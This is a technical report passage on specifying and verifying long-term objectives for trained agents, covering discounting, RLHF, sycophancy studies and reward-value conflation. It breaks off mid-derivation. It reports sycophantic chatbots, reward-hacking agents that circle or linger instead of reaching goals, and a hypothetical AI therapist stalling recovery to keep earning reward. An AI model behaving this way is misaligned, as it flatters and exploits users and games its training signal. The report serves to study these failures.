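# Specifying and Verifying Long-Term Deliberated Objectives for Learned Agents

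## What separates an immediate reward from a deliberated long-term end?

Developers train many AI systems on signals that arrive within seconds or hours, such as a user's rating of an answer, a passed software test, or a point in a game. The people who use them often want results that take far longer to appear. A student who asks a chatbot for help with algebra may give a finished solution a high rating tonight, yet want, on reflection, to be able to solve such problems alone by the spring. Specifying a long-term objective means getting the trained system to base its choices on the student's goal for the spring, and verifying it means checking that the system does so.

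A deliberated end is a goal that a person would endorse after reflection and with the relevant information. A reward is a single number that a learning system receives for one step or one response during training. The standard theory of learning agents already accounts for part of the difference between the two.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the usual model. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, the environment supplies a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives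 the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. When the interaction divides naturally into separate runs, such as plays of a game, each run is called an episode. Time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time, so an action can be applying a voltage to a robot's motor or deciding whether to go to graduate school.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. If the task has no end, that sum may be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

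return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With discounting, the next reward counts in full and each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before it. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Besides discounting, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that stop at a terminal state, and endless tasks in which the objective is the average reward per step.

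With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers use this sum as the agent's effective horizon, a rough count of the steps that matter to its choices. By the rule of thumb in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. The weight on rewards declines gradually, so rewards beyond the horizon still count, but for very little.

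Value is the return an agent can expect from a state onward if it follows a given policy, so unlike reward, it includes a forecast. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with an agent that moves at random over a grid, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Any move out of one special square earns 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent near an edge, where it tends to run into penalties. A second square earns 5 and has a value of 5.3 because the agent lands where it has some chance of reaching more reward.

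The same distinction separates terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as means to something else. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give chess as a clear example. A player wants to win, and protects the queen only so far as that helps. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. A program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

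### One now or three later

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait and receive a reward of 3 ten steps later. There are no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ, the agent compares 1 with 3γ¹⁰.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Worth of the later 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | takes the 1 |
| 0.85 | about 7 | 0.59 | takes the 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.05 | waits |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.71 | waits |

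The agent takes the reward of 1 when γ is below about 0.896 and waits when γ is above it, even though the rewards are the same in every row. Only the agent with γ = 0 is myopic in Sutton and Barto's sense of being concerned only with the next reward. The agent with γ = 0.9 accepts ten rewards of zero in a row to get the eleventh. Its first step of waiting earns nothing but leads to a state with a value of 1.16, which, discounted once, gives the 1.05 in the table.

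Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for later rewards as well as the immediate one. But a higher return does not necessarily mean that an agent better serves a long-term end, because the return only adds up the rewards the environment supplies. Raising the discount factor γ gives later rewards more weight but does not change what they measure.

A higher γ also does not always favour the same kind of option. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². That return peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to zero when γ is 0 or 1. In the paper's example, the agent chooses this path only at intermediate values of γ, because discounting removes most of the gain when γ is near 0 and the later loss cancels most of it when γ is near 1. People discount in a different pattern, which researchers usually model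 as hyperbolic, steep over short delays and shallow over long ones.

Conversations have no rules that assign rewards, as games do, so developers of language models often learn a reward from people's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Van Roy describes the version that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. A person sees two sequences of states and actions (for a chatbot, usually two answers to the same prompt) and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward function, typically a neural network, so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They assume that the chance of picking a sequence depends on how far its total reward exceeds the other's. If one total is higher by 1, the predicted chance of picking that sequence is about 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high reward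 from the fitted function. Rewards such as the 1 and the 3 in the example are then estimates of what somebody would have picked at the moment they were asked.

### Delay, reflection and adoption

With γ at 0.99, waiting is clearly the better choice under the agent's training objective. Training can still go wrong in three ways, which discussions of short-sighted AI often fail to distinguish.

A delay gap occurs when the signal comes before the consequences. If developers end every training episode after five steps, the reward of 3 never arrives. Waiting earns a return of 0, so the agent learns to take the reward of 1, even with γ at exactly 1, because γ can only weight rewards that arrive within the episode. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for human well-being, identifies this delay as the main obstacle. Effects on well-being appear late and are hard to observe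 at scale, so developers train on plentiful substitutes such as engagement, helpfulness and emotional resonance, and the model becomes good at producing those.

A reflection gap occurs when the signal records an impulse instead of the considered judgment it was meant to capture. Suppose the two numbers are a user's ratings, and the user gives the first option a 4 because it flatters them but would give it a 1 on reflection. The agent then compares 4 with at most 3 for waiting, so no discount factor between 0 and 1 will make it wait. Postponing the rating doesn't help if the user is still flattered when they give it. *Position* cites a reported case in which a user in a long and increasingly distressing exchange with a chatbot asked outright for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but the chatbot carried on with the story. The paper treats this as a problem of delay, but it seems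 to me to be at least in part a reflection gap, because the user's more considered wish was already in the conversation and could be learned without waiting months.

A trained agent's choice criterion is the standard by which it actually ranks its options. An adoption gap exists when the agent learns a criterion that differs from its training objective. Suppose the developers set γ at 0.9, and every training case offers 1 now against 3 after ten steps or fewer. An agent that has learned "take the larger number" will choose correctly in every case. If it is later offered 1 now against 3 after thirty steps, it will still wait, although the training objective values the delayed reward at only 0.13 and so favours the 1. Both rules fit the training cases equally well, so developers cannot tell from a perfect training score which one the agent has learned. Such a failure is called goal misgeneralisation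 when the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The adoption gap is easy to overlook because much of the theory concerns the designer's side. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines Sutton's conjecture that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over whole histories of interaction, and distinguishes an agent that holds these preferences itself from one that pursues a designer's preferences. The paper analyses when a suitable reward exists. Even if one does, a company's available ratings may not match it, and a network trained on it may not learn to choose actions according to it.

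Some evidence suggests that language models acquire attitudes to time that nobody specified. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied intertemporal choice, meaning choice between outcomes that differ in both size and delay. The models discounted the future several times less steeply than people do, but this preference was unstable across contexts. The researchers conclude that developers should control it explicitly rather than leave it to emerge from training. These results don't demonstrate an adoption gap, which would require the models to have departed from a stated objective, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model's patience is what its developers intended.

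### Who deliberates?

"Deliberative" can refer to people weighing what end they want before anyone builds it into a machine, or to an agent reasoning, searching or simulating before it acts. Technical writing on agents mostly uses the second sense. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, lists "deliberation-style prompting" as one way to improve how agents act. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that use a world model, which predicts the results of actions, to simulate and look ahead instead of reasoning myopically. The survey adds that developers typically train current designs on short-horizon data or data from one environment, which raises doubts about how well the forecasts generalize.

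In reinforcement learning, "myopic" describes an agent whose discount factor γ is 0. Such an agent gives future rewards no weight, even if it predicts them perfectly, whereas the word ordinarily suggests a failure to foresee them.

A machine's lookahead and a person's reflection on ends can each occur without the other. A video service could search thousands of simulated futures for the one with the most viewing time, an end that few viewers would choose on reflection. A standing order that moves money into a pension every month involves no lookahead by the machine, yet may serve its owner's considered wishes well. Better reasoning by the agent helps achieve a deliberated end only if the agent is pursuing that end.

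### How far ahead an agent looks, and how long a task it can do

A preference horizon is how far ahead an agent gives weight to outcomes. It is distinct from the "time horizon" often cited in discussions of AI progress, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

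Even as a measure of capability, the figure is easy to misread. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50 per cent success rate. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR also stresses that the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" differently, for the future moment at which someone evaluates the outcomes, which is much closer to a preference horizon.

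Either quantity can be high while the other is low. An agent with γ at 0.99 that fails on the sixth step of waiting never reaches the reward of 3, however much weight it gives that reward. An agent that could carry out a hundred steps without error will still take the reward of 1 if its γ is 0.85. Similarly, a coding agent might complete a week of programming and give no weight to whether anyone can maintain the program two years later. A rising time horizon is therefore no evidence that a model has begun to choose by long-term ends, though it does increase how much a badly chosen criterion can affect.

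METR's main task suite also consists of self-contained problems with success criteria that a program can check, unlike most deliberated ends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports new METR measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The account links this unevenness to training by reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but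 is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

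## Why do ratings given in the moment fail to capture long-term ends?

Ratings given in the moment can misrepresent a long-term end in two ways. People may approve of an answer that they would rate lower after reflecting on it or living with its effects. They may also rate an answer highly because they expect it to lead to something good, and the usual training method then treats the expected benefit as if it had already occurred. The evidence on the first problem comes mostly from studies of chatbots and their users. The second is clearest in a small mathematical model and in video games.

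### Approval in the moment

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's responses with a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

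Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI had used user approval both to train the model and to test it, so that test was poorly suited to revealing a fault in the training.

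OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

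Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can have a large effect on a trained model. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two answers 55 times out of 100. Under the model of rater choice usually used in RLHF, the fitted reward for the flattering answer is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. An agent trained only to maximise that reward will give the flattering answer every time. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55, and gives that answer about 98 per cent of the time.

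Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models flatter users and how this affects them. The 11 widely used models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51 per cent of cases.

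They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical model. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

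| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In every experiment, sycophancy raised people's ratings of the response and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received a sycophantic response.

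Training on these quality ratings would make the model more sycophantic. It is less certain that this would harm the participants' long-term ends, because the researchers measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not follow the relationships. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to hold their ground. The comparison also lacks a neutral response. The researchers found that people often read neutral wording as approval.

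Ratings can also be a poor guide to influence. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that an AI had written a reply, the participants rated it lower than when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. But donations did not differ between the groups, so a developer who used "convincing" as a sign of effective advice would have been misled.

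Real conversations show a similar conflict between approval and people's own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more frequent in personal areas such as relationships.

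Among conversations with user feedback, those flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of learned reward function used in RLHF. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on artificial prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more disempowerment potential.

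Users who gave such conversations a thumbs-up were not necessarily mistaken. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely observe what users did afterwards, and they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The clearest sign of a reflection gap is that some users sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". If they had given a thumbs-up before sending the messages, the conversations would have been recorded as successes despite their later regret.

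*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

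Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored lower on well-being, relative to their starting scores, than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The difference was 0.09 on a scale that combined several questionnaires. By the follow-up a few weeks later, it was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who scored conversations by how people felt at the end would have favoured the hobby chats, even though both kinds of conversation had much the same later effect. Counting how many people took the advice would have favoured the personal conversations, which the later results didn't support either.

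Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the advice was better than no conversation. Participants who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve. The trial also covered a single conversation, and the researchers filtered out replies a classifier had flagged as harmful, so it reveals little about people who rely on a chatbot for months.

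Social media companies faced this problem earlier because they often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli and colleagues, compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm selected more tweets that were angry or hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but risked showing them more of what they already agreed with. Asking people what they want improves on tracking their clicks, but their answers are still judgments made in the moment.

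*Position* accepts that immediate ratings work well when a user can judge success at once, for example when checking whether a program runs. For personal advice, it proposes that companies offer an optional mode optimised and evaluated by delayed outcomes, such as reduced regret and progress towards a user's goals. Users could choose whether the model should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them.

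### Ratings that contain a forecast

An easier remedy would be to ask raters to consider the consequences before they judge. People already do this to some extent, and it can make their ratings better informed. But a forecast of future benefit is what reinforcement learning calls a value, and an agent that treats values as rewards can fail badly.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier kind of ice cream. Her choice is the same whether vegetables are a terminal goal, as in the first case, or an instrumental one, as in the second.

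The usual RLHF model of choice compares two clips of behaviour by their total rewards. If clip h passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on, and clip h′ passes through s₀′, s₁′ and so on, the assumed probability of choosing h is

P(h over h′) = σ(Σ r(sₜ) − Σ r(sₜ′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Van Roy gives a simple case in which the assumption fails. A robot moves around a grid where only the square with the treasure carries a reward. The formula predicts that a person will be indifferent between two clips that both stop short of the treasure, but real people would tend to choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

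Marklund and colleagues therefore use a model in which people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the rewards within the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends:

score(h) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V\*(s_T).

The probability of choosing h is again σ of the difference between the two scores. In this paper, an agent's objective is its average reward per step over an endless run. V\*(s) is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the best achievable average when the agent starts from s and acts optimally.

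Suppose people choose in this way, but developers fit the usual formula to their choices. Take two one-step clips that start in the same state s₀ and end in states a and b. The person's probability of choosing the clip that ends in a is

σ(r(s₀) + V(a) − r(s₀) − V(b)) = σ(V(a) − V(b)).

The fitted model, whose learned reward is written r̂, gives the same choice a probability of

σ(r̂(s₀) + r̂(a) − r̂(s₀) − r̂(b)) = σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).

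With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two probabilities equal, so r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b). If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is the paper's Theorem 2. At every step, the agent therefore receives a forecast as its reward instead of the true reward. The theorem holds for whatever values the person assigns to states, so any mistake the person makes about what leads to what becomes part of the reward.

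Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, and the fit then produces a mixture of reward and value. The paper defines such a mixture precisely. A learned or hand-written reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the learned reward is pure value, as in Theorem 2. The definition includes the constants c and k because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount to it in every state does not change which policies it favours. It excludes cases where r and V\* already rank policies identically.

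### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding an agent for reaching states that people value can fail badly, even when those states lie on the way to what people want. Their example environment has only three states, and in each one the agent can choose "move" or "stay".

- The common state gives a reward of 0. If the agent stays, it remains there. If it moves, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
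- The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1. The agent can remain there as long as it likes, or move to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The person wants the agent to keep moving. If M is 20 and ε is 1/100, each cycle takes an average of 102 steps: 100 in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A cycle earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

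Now suppose the proxy reward used in training is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a cycle earns 1 + 20 = 21, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. The trained agent therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step.

| Reward used | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average from cycling | Average from staying at the instrumental goal |
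|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| Proxy with one error | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Pure value, as in Theorem 2 | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

Even a smaller error can trap the agent. If the other two rewards are unchanged, staying at the instrumental goal becomes the better option once the proxy reward there exceeds about 0.2, or about 1 per cent of the reward at the terminal goal. The proxy in the second row mixes reward and value with a β of about 0.10, but for these values of M and ε, any β above about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent.

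Theorem 1 generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation β\* above 0. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. The proof works for ε below β\*/3 and M above 9/β\*², which means M above 900 when β\* is 0.1. The trap can also appear well outside these bounds, as the example with M = 20 shows.

Developers who used one-step comparisons in this environment would learn the pure value in the last row as their reward, and Theorem 3 applies to it. The true average is again −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 1/100, an M just over 1.01 is enough, so complete conflation can do harm without a very large final reward.

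This can happen even when the people providing the comparisons make no errors of foresight. At the instrumental goal, a person comparing "move" with "stay" values moving about 1.19 more, and so picks it about 77 per cent of the time. The learned reward reproduces that preference, with 19.8 for the terminal goal and 18.6 for the instrumental goal. An agent that looked only at its next reward would move on, as intended, but one that adds up rewards can collect 18.6 at every step by staying, while moving on gives it 19.8 once and then 0 for a long time. Staying gives the higher return once the discount factor γ is above about 0.06. Training the agent to be more far-sighted makes the problem worse, because each learned reward already includes future value, which the agent then counts again at every step.

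### Rewarding progress safely

Designers often reward progress because an agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly. This practice, known as reward shaping, can cause the same kind of trap. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting a reward each time it approached, without ever arriving.

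Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to avoid this in their 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ(s), which can be an estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the terms in the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs. For instance, the agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁, and the next discounted reward subtracts γΦ(s₁). In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This shifts the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The extra reward can help the agent find it sooner.

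The three-state example uses average reward instead of a discounted sum, so γ in the formula for F is 1. Suppose the instrumental goal has a potential of 2 and the other states have a potential of 0. The agent gains 2 when it arrives at the instrumental goal, loses 2 when it leaves, and gains nothing extra while it stays. The average reward is still 0.19 for cycling and −1 for staying. The faulty proxy also added 2 to the reward at the instrumental goal, raising it from −1 to 1, but it did so at every step the agent spent there. In the bicycle experiment, an equal penalty for moving away would have left each circle with no net reward.

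A reward learned from comparisons lacks this protection because it gives the agent a state's full value at every visit, whereas potential-based shaping would give it only the change in value. Using the learned reward as a potential would not be enough to fix this. If developers replaced r̂(s′) with r̂(s′) − r̂(s), the gains and losses would cancel over any long run, and every policy in the three-state example would average zero. Shaping works only when it is added to a separate true reward. The fitted function combines reward and forecast in one number, and developers cannot tell from the function which part is which.

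A safer kind of forecast is an action's advantage, which is its expected long-run result minus that of the best action available in the same state. Because the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others, an agent cannot build up a positive total by repeating an intermediate step. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues (2024) noted that a learned reward equal to the advantage leaves the best policies unchanged. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when trained on a learned reward that only approximated the advantage.

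### From the example to real systems

The paper attributes the trap to two features of the environment. High-reward states are hard to revisit, and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. Both features appear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback, and in this game the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for it only once, but it can stay on the ladder for any length of time.

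Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. If developers learned a reward function from professional therapists' choices between transcripts, it would probably reward these first short efforts. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the reward would stop. An agent could therefore get more reward by having the patient repeat one-minute exercises than by moving on to the longer ones that lead to recovery. The provider could fix this fault after noticing it, but the agent might then settle on another intermediate step.

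The mathematical results are narrower than these examples. Theorems 1 and 3 cover only the three-state environment, and the researchers leave a more general theorem to future work. They warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted mixture of reward and value. Theorem 2 applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, but it assumes unlimited data, one-step comparisons and people who choose by bootstrapped return, whereas real choices are less consistent.

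How much the trap threatens language models depends partly on how developers train them. If each training episode consists of a single answer, the agent receives its learned reward once and cannot gain more by lingering. Forecasts still cause a problem, because an answer that only looks likely to help receives the same reward as one that does help. A student may rate a clear worked solution highly because they expect it to improve their algebra, and training will reinforce such solutions whether or not the student learns anything. (Some researchers have tried replacing the forecast with feedback given after simulated consequences, in experiments covered later in this report.) The risk of lingering arises when developers add up learned rewards over many turns, as they would for a tutor or therapist that works with someone for weeks.

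One possible remedy is to change the model of how people choose. Van Roy notes that developers can fit the bootstrapped-return formula directly, learning both a reward function and a value function from the same choices, and then train the agent on the reward alone. People could then judge a step by where they think it leads without their forecast becoming a goal for the agent. This depends on separating the two functions cleanly, however, and Marklund and colleagues caution that perfect separation may be too difficult. In their example with M = 20, a reward function that was still about 6 per cent value would keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

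## Can a reward function and a discount rate express a long-term end?

Even if developers could separate reward from forecast perfectly, they would still have to write a person's end as an objective an agent can maximise. In standard reinforcement learning, that objective is defined by a numerical reward at each step and a discount factor. Many long-term ends fit this form only if the agent's state includes a record of what has already happened, and some may not fit it at all.

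### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that maximising expected total reward can capture any goal. Bowling and colleagues made this precise by asking which preferences over histories a reward can reproduce. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. Because the world is uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. A person prefers one policy to another if, at every history length beyond some point, they prefer the lottery produced by the first policy to the one produced by the second.

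The theorem rests on five axioms. Each excludes some ends that people might have.

| Axiom | Requirement | An end that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other | A choice between two careers that a person cannot rank |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | A group decision in which majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A |
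| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged | A limit on average risk |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a number from 0 to 1 | "Keep doing whatever you did first" |

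The first four are the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern used for expected utility theory. They guarantee that there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. A designer could then reward each step with the change in u it causes. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, which can be too much for an agent or a designer to track. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

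The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible futures, and write t·A for the future in which t happens first and A follows. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 that makes the person indifferent between two gambles, whatever A and B are:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

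Setting the expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

A shared first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

This is the ordinary return, written one step at a time, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount function of this kind reproduce them. The preferences also determine the discount. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the agent adds up its rewards, and a γ(t) of 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with showing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that might count as rational.

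The preferences may belong to a designer rather than the agent, and the two may observe different things. In the algebra example, a school might see exam results in the spring, while the chatbot sees only its own conversations. The theorem still applies if the histories consist of the school's observations. The school computes each reward, multiplies it by the product of the discounts so far and passes the result to the agent, which only has to add up the results. The agent may need memory to maximise such a reward, because its latest observation may not reveal what the reward depends on. An end that leaves no trace in the designer's observations, such as whether the student still remembers the algebra at forty, falls outside the theorem.

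### A task that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of axioms. A designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The researchers ask whether any Markov reward would make an agent's values agree with that specification. They found tasks of all three kinds for which no such reward exists. In one, an agent in a grid world may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

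A smaller example shows why. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, left (L) and right (R). The actions don't affect which state comes next. Two letters describe a policy, so LR means going left in state 1 and right in state 2. The designer accepts LL and RR and rejects LR and RL.

Every policy visits the states on the same schedule, because the actions do not affect it. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and let r(1,L) be the expected reward for going left in state 1. The values from the start are:

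V(LL) = d₁r(1,L) + d₂r(2,L)

V(RR) = d₁r(1,R) + d₂r(2,R)

V(LR) = d₁r(1,L) + d₂r(2,R)

V(RL) = d₁r(1,R) + d₂r(2,L)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

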